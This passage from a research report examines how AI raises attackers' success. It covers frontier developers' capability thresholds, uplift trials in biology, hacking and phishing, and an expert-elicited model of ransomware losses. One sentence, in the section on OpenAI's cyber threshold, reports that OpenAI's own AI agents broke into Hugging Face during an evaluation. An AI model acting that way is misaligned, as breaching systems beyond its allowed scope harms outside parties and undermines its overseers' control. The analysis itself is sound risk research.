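An analyst who distrusts every estimate of intent can leave intent out of the threat model. Brown and Cox mention that the US military tests how well infrastructure would withstand the worst attacks adversaries are capable of. Most large AI developers use a similar approach for their models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published safety policies. The first common element it lists is the *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new protections.

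It is reasonable to assume that at least one user of a popular service is willing to carry out an attack. If one person in a million would commit mass murder given the means, and users are like everyone else, a service with 10 million users almost certainly has such a person among them. Developers also have little choice but to assume this, because they can't test a model's future users before release, and an attack that has never happened leaves no record of how many people would try it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes the related point in a footnote that some new risks may need significant safeguards even though the harm has never occurred.

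The thresholds usually describe who receives the help and how much help is too much. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at its High level, and during development as well for models at its Critical level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) has separate thresholds for known and new weapons. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) uses "Critical Capability Levels", and since April 2026 it has also had "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains. The Google entry below is quoted from the Frontier Model Forum's list of its members' cyber thresholds.

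| Threshold | Who gets the help | How much help |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, to create a known threat |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model does all the work | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or making a known or new biological one unaided |
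| OpenAI, cyber, High | Not stated | Removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Significant help to obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Replacing one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise need |
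| Google DeepMind, cyber | Not stated | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic, and compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic revised this threshold in May to match the threat more closely, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The policy's other two thresholds cover AI systems that might commit sabotage and AI that automates research. None of the four covers cyberattacks.

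A model reaches OpenAI's highest cyber threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, whether or not anyone wants to carry out such an attack. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided its model Astra might qualify and began to monitor every use of the model that involved tools. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* announced that the model did qualify, the first to do so. OpenAI says it will revise the framework that sets the threshold. One reason is that its own AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation.

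Developers do consider intent once a model has crossed a threshold and they are choosing protections. The safeguards in OpenAI's framework include giving access only to people the company trusts not to cause severe harm and monitoring for users who are trying to cause it. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from the filters that block dangerous answers. Both companies are judging particular customers, about whom they can collect evidence, rather than estimating how many people in the world want to kill.

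Intent also plays a small part in the Frontier Model Forum's advice on threat models. The Forum suggests that developers start with the worst plausible outcomes, using past disasters such as NotPetya, surveys of experts, and workshops. They should then write detailed scenarios that name the attacker, the weaknesses exploited, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage, and find the stages where AI help would matter most. Developers should also state which adversary intentions they are considering. This determines which scenarios the model includes, but doesn't require developers to estimate how likely those intentions are.

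### What capability thresholds don't measure

The Frontier Model Forum compares four kinds of threshold. The computing power used to train a model is the easiest to measure but a poor guide to danger. Thresholds based on risk itself would be the most direct, but the Forum considers future risks too complex and uncertain to estimate reliably. Outcome thresholds, which measure how far a model advances a particular harmful scenario, depend on realistic scenarios. The Forum acknowledges that capability thresholds are a compromise. They are the most common choice for cyber risk because they track danger better than computing power does and are easier to measure than risk.

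Critics reply that a company can then apply its capability thresholds perfectly without learning how much risk it is creating, because the result is the same whether ten people or ten thousand would misuse the model. The same method would rank a friendly neighbour's navy as high as an equally capable hostile one, which is the mistake that multiplying by intent was meant to prevent.

A capability threshold can also miss harm that builds up from small gains. Suppose a threshold applies only to models that at least double a beginner's chance of success. One model doubles that chance from 2% to 4% for a group that makes 100 attempts a year, which adds 2 successful attacks. Another raises it only to 2.4%, but for a group that makes 10,000 attempts, which adds 40. Only the first model crosses the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum lists as an open question whether to worry more about small gains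 for a large population of novices or a gain that lets one attacker do enormous harm.

Naming an actor in a threshold also leaves other actors out. Most cyber thresholds concern people with little skill, and the Forum points out that the frameworks generally do not discuss highly skilled, well-funded attackers, who may be able to do the most damage. It also notes that words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material" leave developers to decide how much help is acceptable.

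*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the risk-management group SaferAI, scored twelve of these policies and found that no developer had published a probability or severity for the harms it identified. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the developer would accept. Without a stated limit, a developer's choice of safeguards implicitly sets the acceptable level of risk, and outsiders have no standard to check that choice against. The low scores are not surprising, because SaferAI compared the policies with practices that industries such as aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop. Its score for Anthropic is also based on an older version of the company's policy.

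Some thresholds depend on unstated estimates of risk. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm", which depends on how many people attack and how often they succeed. Testing the model can't measure either of these, so deciding whether it has crossed the threshold requires a judgement about attackers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, criticises the company for still relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

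Anthropic has moved furthest towards assessing risk directly. Its earlier policies tied each capability level to required protections, and the company promised to pause if it could not implement them, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. Since February 2026 the policy has instead required a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, the report must assess the "remaining absolute risk" after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk because of competitors' models. The remaining risk depends partly on how many people would attempt an attack, which capability thresholds let a company avoid estimating. The policy does not require a numerical answer, although Anthropic's summary of the change says the reports "quantify risk".

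## How much AI help raises people's success in controlled trials

AI developers set their thresholds at "significant" or "meaningful" help, and the loss formula depends on how much AI changes an attacker's chance of success. Researchers can estimate this change by giving AI models to some people and not others, then setting everyone the same task. The most detailed results so far come from biology.

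### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign volunteers to a group that can use AI models and the internet or to a control group that has only the internet. If volunteers chose their own group, those who chose AI might already be more able or more determined, and researchers could mistake the effect of those traits for the effect of AI.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so both groups work on a harmless task that requires some of the same skills. The researchers set a standard in advance and count how many people in each group meet it. Ideally, whoever judges the results doesn't know which group each participant was in.

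Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recommend testing uplift with a task that is safe, resembles what the attacker in the threat model would do, and is so hard that almost nobody in the control group can finish it. A task that most people can finish without AI leaves little room to detect uplift, but if hardly anyone in either group finishes, a few lucky or unlucky participants can decide the result.

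The paper's own pilot, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, had ten participants, all employees with no laboratory experience. They spent about three days trying to get bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five with OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of the AI group would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably made the groups' results more alike. After a second attempt, four of the five with AI had succeeded. The paper gives the control group's final total as three, but the attempts it describes add up to two successes.

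Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should aim for detailed observation and not worry much about statistical significance. The organisers of a much larger trial set out to get a statistically reliable answer. They held it in the summer when many of the models it tested were new.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The research organisation Active Site ran that trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. According to METR (2026), one reason for the trial was that o3 had outperformed most virologists on written questions, but nobody knew whether that ability would help a novice in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which describes the trial as the largest and longest of its kind.

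The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They worked alone in 39 sessions of four hours each, on five harmless tasks that together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody told them what procedure to follow. Seventy-seven could use the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. GPT-5 became available partway through. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

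The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI did so, as did five without it.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Measuring out liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
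| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

The intervals show roughly which true effects are compatible with the data. All of them include no effect from AI (a ratio of 1 or a difference of 0), and most also include a large benefit.

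The trial was too small, given how few participants succeeded. Its planners had assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, while surveyed experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. It would have detected a rise to about 17% nearly three-quarters of the time. The result is therefore evidence against a very large benefit, but provides little evidence for or against a doubling of the odds.

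Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Amodei has suggested that AI models may already double or triple the chance of success in some relevant areas. On this estimate, doubling is possible but tripling is unlikely, at least for novices with the models of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

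AI did seem to get people further. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without. This was the only statistically significant difference in success rates on any single task, and it could be due to chance, since there were five tasks and two ways of counting participants.

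The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave participants the wrong sequences and materials. People with AI asked for materials sooner than the control group, but were no quicker to ask for the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This fits Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that written instructions leave out much of what a beginner needs.

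However, the results for growing cells don't fit that argument well. The organisers expected the task to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the control group managed it without a teacher or AI.

People who succeeded at one task were also more likely to succeed at another. In the control group, 18.4% assembled the DNA and 11.8% produced the virus. If the two outcomes were unrelated, about 2% would have done both, but at least 6.6% did. This is partly because the trial counted people who dropped out as failing every task they had not finished.

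### Ratios and absolute differences

Measuring RNA had the highest ratio in the trial, 1.58, but growing cells had the largest difference, 13.6 percentage points. If 1,000 novices tried each task, AI would add about 38 successes at measuring RNA and about 136 at growing cells. Ranking the two tasks by ratio would therefore mislead anyone who wanted to know how many more people would succeed.

The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is convenient because it can go straight into the loss formula, but it depends on how hard the test task was. If 55% of people succeed without AI, the ratio can't be higher than about 1.8, whereas if 5% succeed, it could be as high as 20. A ratio measured on a safe task may be badly wrong for a real attack that is much harder or easier.

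The ratio is also unstable when few people succeed. If two more people with AI had completed the core tasks, the ratio would have risen from 0.79 to 1.18, which could have been reported as an 18% gain. The difference in success rates would have moved from −1.4 to 1.2 percentage points, which shows more clearly how little had changed.

Some studies report an odds ratio instead. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance has odds of 1 and an 80% chance has odds of 4. Going from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds by 4 but the chance of success by only 1.6. The two ratios are close when success is rare; otherwise, the odds ratio is farther from 1.

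### Biology on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than novices without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is the best-known figure for novices, and it is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with AI, rising about 12 percentage points from about 5% to over 17%.

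The 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. This kept differences in ability from distorting the comparison, but the results for most of the question sets depended on the same ten people. The other 47 participants, who could program, did the coding problems either with AI or without it. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

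| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| One coding task with DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

Novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the result doesn't show that AI makes a novice as capable as a virologist.

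AI did not improve participants' results on Long-Form Virology. The researchers had given every participant the main scientific paper on the subject, and they suspect this removed the part of the work where AI would have helped. If so, AI may have helped on the other tests largely by finding the right information. The test is weak evidence either way, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to answer.

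The novices did not always make good use of the models. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research skills, they scored 42.2% with AI, while the best model working alone scored 60.5%. People with AI were also overconfident, and were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% certain. In a laboratory, a confident mistake could waste weeks of work.

This study and the Active Site trial used similar AI models, so progress in AI doesn't explain why novices became about three and a half times as accurate on computer tasks but perhaps only 1.4 times as successful in laboratory work. Laboratory work requires manual skill and practice, which may account for most of the gap. The laboratory trial also lasted eight weeks, which probably gave the control group time to catch up by trial and error. In the computer study, scores without AI hardly improved over time. AI may therefore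 help an attacker in a hurry more than the final laboratory success rates suggest.

### Whether experts gain more than novices

Two studies from 2024 included experienced people. RAND asked teams to write plans for a biological attack and found no significant difference between the plans of teams with a language model and those of teams without one. OpenAI gave written tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, with half of each group using GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

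More recent models have helped experts considerably. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the model's tests and risks, reports that people with doctorates did 1.97 times as well on a written virology task with the model as with the internet alone. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers two trials of AI help in biology, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic scenario. PhD-level biologists with AI earned 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, but no plan was fully workable.

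For the experts, that is a ratio of about 1.7 and a difference of 27 percentage points. The novices in the Scale AI study gained more in proportion, with a ratio of about 3.5, but less in absolute terms, with a difference of 12 points, much like the amateur in the earlier example. The comparison is rough because the two groups took different tests and used different models. In OpenAI's study, where both groups did the same tasks, the experts gained more on both reported measures of accuracy, but the gains were small enough to be due to chance.

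Experts may also benefit more because they notice when a model is wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a risk assessment in which biologists and chemists tried to plan attacks with the model. The model was sometimes wrong about scale by a factor of ten or more, and it made up figures for yields and doses. Users who knew how to challenge its advice caught more of these errors, while others carried them into their plans.

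The same card describes an exercise that seems to favour people with less specialised training. Five biologists with doctorates, two of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using AI and had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from the non-specialists', and the best non-specialist team outscored a specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

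That exercise had no group without AI, so it can't show how much the model helped. The participants' opinions are not a good substitute. In the Active Site trial, people who used AI became less convinced over the eight weeks that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Both laboratory trials tested only novices, so they do not measure how much AI would help a trained biologist in the lab. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by an organiser of the Active Site trial, recommends that researchers start testing designs for expert trials now, because such trials will be much harder to run.

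### Hacking

There is less evidence about people using AI to attack computers. In 2024 Meta tested 62 employees, half of them experienced in offensive security. They attempted one hacking exercise with only the internet, then a similar one with the company's Llama 3 model as well. Neither the experienced group nor the novices improved significantly. Everyone did the exercise without AI first, so any improvement could have come from practice.

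*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one person using an AI agent system in "capture the flag" contests, in which competitors solve security puzzles. It compared the results of this person, who was new to the contests, with those of people who had competed nationally without AI agents. The study suggests that AI can give beginners an overview and let them think about strategy early on. But the participant was a skilled IT professional, and a study of one person can't separate the effect of the AI from that person's talent.

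*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) tested non-experts on defensive work. They did better with a language model, most clearly at recognising intrusions in network traffic records, which few of them had much experience with. This supports the idea that AI helps people do security work they were not trained for. But in the loss formula, better defenders reduce the chance that an attack succeeds, so the result can't be directly counted as uplift for attackers.

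Developers now measure hacking ability mostly by having AI agents attempt attacks on their own, which is cheaper and faster than recruiting volunteers. These tests show what a model can do, but not how much it improves a particular person's performance.

### Phishing

Phishing trials are easier to run because researchers can send or show people different emails and compare how they respond, instead of training attackers.

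*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which an automated system researched its targets online and wrote them personalised phishing emails. People clicked a link in 54% of cases, compared with 12% for traditional phishing emails. Emails written by human experts did about as well as the AI's.

The size of this uplift depends on what the attacker was doing before. A criminal who used to send the same crude email to everybody would get 4.5 times as many clicks from using AI. One who already employed a skilled writer would get no more clicks per email, but the AI would be cheaper and could write to many more people, so the gain belongs in the number of attempts rather than the chance of success. The Microsoft figure that CSIS cites is also 4.5 times, so it may come from the same experiment and should not count as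 separate confirmation.

Two studies from 2026 asked people to judge emails instead of measuring real clicks. In one of them, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, one group rated phishing emails from an archive of real attacks, and another rated emails that a language model had written using people's public social media posts. The two groups had similar knowledge of phishing. The AI emails averaged 4.17 for realism, and the archived ones averaged 3.77. Among the AI emails, the more personal ones seemed less suspicious.

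*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) collected 1,436 ratings of AI-written emails with four levels of personalisation. People said they would click the link in 36.9% of cases. The most personalised emails were 7.6 points more convincing than the least personalised on a 0 to 100 scale (95% interval 4.1 to 11.1). Each extra level raised the odds that a person intended to click by 28%, so the odds about doubled from the lowest level to the highest. Because AI wrote all the emails in this analysis, it measures how much personal information helps, not how much better AI is than a human writer.

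What people say they would click on may differ a lot from what they click on during a busy workday. Taking part in a study also reminds people to think about emails, which probably makes them more careful. Even if people do click, that completes only one step of the attack.

### How far the models have moved on

Almost all the models in these trials are now out of date. The Active Site participants used models from mid-2025. Anthropic has since released several more capable generations, most recently Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test without human help, compared with 27.7% for novices using AI in the Scale AI study.

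Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached the company's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. It treats Claude Opus 5.5 the same way, according to that model's *System Card* (2026). The company does this as a precaution, not because of a measured result, and says it is difficult to be fully confident either way about Mythos 5.1. It judges that neither model has reached the threshold for new weapons.

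Higher test scores for AI models may not bring equal gains in the laboratory. Novices who had o3 rarely completed the core tasks, even though the model scored highly on tests. Newer models could help more by giving correct DNA sequences, a clear weakness in 2025, but they would help less with manual skill.

Safeguards also affect the comparison. The Active Site trial measured what the models could do with their safety classifiers off. Anthropic makes Fable available to everyone, but with strong biology safeguards. Only approved users can use Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions. An ordinary user may therefore get less help from a newer model than its test scores suggest. In the Scale AI study, however, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

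Running large trials more often would be one way to keep up. GovAI's article proposes one every six months. According to the article, the main obstacle is finding people who can organise them, not money. Anthropic may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the state of the art, because it doesn't expect the results to change its risk assessment.

### Volunteers and real attackers

None of these trials had participants who wanted to hurt anyone. The Active Site volunteers earned an hourly wage and a bonus at the end for work that was legal and safe. Even so, 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions. A person driven by hatred or ideology might keep going where a student would quit, or might be too impatient to last a week. The trial can't show which is more common, so it doesn't answer Amodei's question about the patience of would-be attackers.

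The trial lasted eight weeks, which is long for an experiment but short for a weapons programme. Participants worked only four hours a day, and the rules barred them from studying at home or asking other people for advice. A real attacker could do both, which would raise the chance of success with or without AI. But Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and it split the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to complete a whole project.

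The volunteers had no reason to fear arrest either, and could repeat a task as often as they liked. For someone working in secret, each new attempt and each order of supplies risks attracting attention. By reducing the number of attempts, AI could help such a person more than one would expect from the completion rates. Among people who succeeded at growing cells, the median number of attempts was three with AI and four without. If every attempt carried a 5% risk of discovery, the total risk would be about 14% for three attempts and 19% for four.

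## Whether gains at single steps multiply across a whole attack

Uplift trials measure how well people do on separate tasks, but a real attack succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds. Gains at several steps could therefore multiply, as they did in the invented eight-step attack. How much they multiply depends on how much AI helps at each step and on whether the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate this for cyberattacks. More recently, the UK government has tested whether AI agents can complete whole attacks on simulated networks.

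### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray and colleagues, from SaferAI and other organisations, describe an attack by its actor, target and method. They kept the nine combinations that have happened often or could realistically happen, and in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. They excluded, for example, amateurs attacking critical infrastructure.

| Attacker | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|
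| OC1 | Small and mid-sized organisations | Phishing and invoice fraud |
| OC2 | Organisations with sensitive data | Bought passwords, data theft, extortion |
| OC2 | Small and mid-sized companies | Phishing for passwords to sell to other criminals |
| OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecoms firms | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails |
| OC3 | Small companies | Ransomware |
| OC3 | Large companies | Ransomware |
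| OC4 | A regional electricity network | Sabotage |
| OC4 | A major electricity network | Sabotage |
| OC5 | A large weapons and aerospace contractor | Espionage with malware that keeps rewriting itself |

The ransomware and electricity scenarios come in pairs so that the results might show whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger victims.

For each scenario, the team estimated the four factors of the loss formula as they would be without useful AI. They broke the chance of success into steps using the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, and generally included a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack. For instance, a ransomware gang must get into the network, but it doesn't have to secure long-term access, because many gangs now finish within a day. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, given that the previous step worked. Each step counts as either a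 complete success or a complete failure, and the calculation mostly ignores alternative routes to the same goal.

### From benchmark scores to yearly losses

To include AI in the calculation, Murray and colleagues measured its capability with two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of 40 security puzzles, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench consists of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Language models ranked the flaws by difficulty, and a security expert checked part of the ranking.

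The team then asked cybersecurity experts what would happen if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task and all the easier ones. The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. For every factor and difficulty level, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. With ten factors and five difficulty levels, each expert gave 50 sets of estimates for a single scenario, the ransomware attack on a small company. The experts discussed their answers in an online workshop and then revised them.

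The team also used simulated experts for all nine scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the questions as five invented specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

Finally, a computer drew a random value for each factor from the range one expert had given and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times with different experts produced a distribution of possible yearly losses. Each draw uses only one expert's answers, so a consistently pessimistic expert's estimates stay together instead of being averaged with other experts' estimates.

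The link between benchmarks and attacks is the weakest part of the method. AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best system on BountyBench at the time had found five flaws, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47 by difficulty. Murray and colleagues added up these ranks and treated the system as able to find flaws 1 to 14, although it had found only two of those. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, which is central to the phishing scenarios.

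### Ransomware against small companies

Human experts made estimates for a scenario in which gangs of about ten people rent ransomware from a larger criminal group. The gangs break in through a flaw in internet-facing software, copy the victim's data and then lock it, so they can threaten both to publish the data and to withhold the key. The victims have 75 to 250 employees and yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million.

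Nobody has counted these gangs, so Murray and colleagues worked down from a rough total. They assumed that 700 groups and individuals rent ransomware, and that about 200 of these are gangs of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of those gangs attack small companies, that 40% of that group both steal and lock data, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws. That leaves about 10 gangs. The share that both steal and lock data is especially doubtful, because other sources in the paper put data theft at 83% to 96% of ransomware cases. Raising that share from 40% to 90% would give about 21 gangs.

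The team had three estimates of how many attempts each gang makes in a year: 150 from how much work ten people can do, 350 from records of past successes, and 400 from how often a gang needs a payment to keep its members motivated. They settled on 200. The estimates depend partly on the rest of the calculation. To get 350, the team divided the number of known successes by a success rate of 10%. If the true rate were 20%, the same records would imply only 175 attempts.

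| Step | Chance without AI |
|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% |
| Locking the data | 80% |

These probabilities multiply to 10.9%. Murray and colleagues treat the other steps, such as copying out the data, as very likely to work, and assume that about 30% of victims pay. Ten gangs making 200 attempts each would therefore hit about 218 companies a year, and about 66 would pay. The gangs aim for an average payment of $100,000, so they would collect about $6.6 million. Victims would also have to pay for recovery.

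The same figures show what AI could add. The rows after the baseline below are illustrations, not the experts' estimates.

| Case | Chance of success | Companies hit | Ransoms paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.9% | 218 | 66 |
| AI makes only spreading to other machines certain | 16.8% | 336 | 101 |
| AI halves the chance of failure at all five steps | 37.9% | 757 | 227 |
| AI makes all five steps certain | 100% | 2,000 | 600 |
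| As above, with twice as many gangs making twice as many attempts | 100% | 8,000 | 2,400 |

Halving the chance of failure at each of the five steps makes the attack about 3.5 times as likely to succeed, so the gains do multiply. But the chance of success can't rise above about nine times the baseline, which it reaches when every step is certain to succeed. Any further rise in losses has to come from more gangs, more attempts or more damage per victim.

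The human experts disagreed about which of these would change with AI. Several pointed out that the hardest part of joining a ransomware group is not technical, since one large group, LockBit, asked new members for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work without a group by using old ransomware code. The experts were especially divided on whether AI would persuade more victims to pay. A capable AI might pick out more damaging files to threaten with, but many companies have a fixed policy on paying, and police forces have professional negotiators.

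### Where the estimated risk rises

Murray and colleagues estimated losses for AI at the level of October 2025, when the best model solved about half of Cybench, and for an AI able to solve every task in both benchmarks. Estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios with the weaker AI, and generally higher still with the stronger one. The team had chosen scenarios in which they expected AI to help, which makes the seven out of nine less impressive.

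No single factor explained most of the increase, and the main driver differed from scenario to scenario. The team calculated each factor's share using logarithms, so that the shares add up even though the factors multiply. For example, if the chance of success doubles and the number of attackers rises by 41%, losses rise 2.8-fold. The chance of success accounts for two-thirds of that increase, because a doubling is the same as two successive rises of 41%. In most cases, several factors rose together, which is the condition for compounding across factors.

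The number of attempts per attacker was never the main driver. The simulated experts thought gangs would hold back because more attacks would increase their chances of getting caught and require more infrastructure. This goes against the simplest form of the view that AI brings more of the same attacks, in which only the number of attempts rises. But the total number of attacks can still rise a lot if more people become attackers. It rose most for phishing and for data theft with bought passwords.

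The team found no clear link between how strong an attacker was and how much AI increased the risk, except that amateur phishing had the largest increase with October 2025 AI. That result calls for caution because it depends on benchmarks that don't test deception. The simulated experts presumably drew on general knowledge of what language models can write.

Ransomware showed little sign of target uplift. The number of gangs attacking small companies rose, but the number attacking large ones barely did. For electricity networks, the number of attackers grew faster for large targets, but the number of successful attacks grew faster for small ones.

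### Why estimated risk can fall

October 2025 AI reduced the estimated risk in only two scenarios, espionage by a top-level state and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought the tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. In the espionage scenario, all four factors fell. Small losses multiply just as small gains do. If each of four factors drops by 5%, their product drops by 19%, and a 10% drop in each lowers the product by 34%.

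Part of the fall is an artefact of how the team turned guesses into averages. Suppose the number of attackers without AI is most likely 10 but could be anything from 1 to 40. For such a lopsided range, Murray and colleagues calculate the mean as:

Mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

This gives a mean of 13.5. A simulated expert who thinks AI changes nothing might repeat the most likely value of 10 but give a narrower range, from 5 to 15, which would lower the mean by 26%, to 10. The team noticed that the simulated experts did often give narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline.

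A real drop also seems unlikely to last. A state's best hackers can stop using a tool that gets in their way, so AI should reduce the risk from them only while they misjudge how useful it is. The simulated experts acknowledged that such attackers could probably limit the problem.

### Errors multiply too

For ransomware against small companies, the simulated experts' estimates of the chances at each step were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage, were up to 70% lower. An estimator who is 70% lower on each of three quantities ends up 97% lower on their product. This compounding may be why the humans' estimates of the total increase were in places more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

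The team could not tell whether the human or the simulated experts were more accurate. Human experts also disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, and the gap widened as the imagined AI became more capable. If the human experts were more accurate, the results for the other eight scenarios, which rely on simulated experts alone, are probably too low.

Other choices push the estimates up. The calculation includes no new defences, because the team expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. It also assumes that every attacker can fully use the AI's abilities. Suppose instead that one attacker in ten gets past the safeguards and becomes certain to succeed at the five ransomware steps, while the rest stay at 10.9%. The average chance of success would be about 20%, which is less than twice the baseline instead of nine times.

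For these reasons, Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. They think the results can help compare options, such as which defences to improve first. Numbers also have an advantage over words like "significant" because events can prove them wrong. As *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out, if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and recorded losses don't change, its makers know they have to revise it.

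The strongest models of late 2026 are far beyond the AI level they called current, so the estimates for an AI that solves every benchmark task probably reflect today's risk more closely.

### AI-assisted computer worms

A chain with one dominant bottleneck behaves differently from the ransomware example, in which no single step was very hard. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by the research organisation GovAI, examines a chain with such a bottleneck. It covers worms (malware that copies itself from one computer to the next) that damage data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya.

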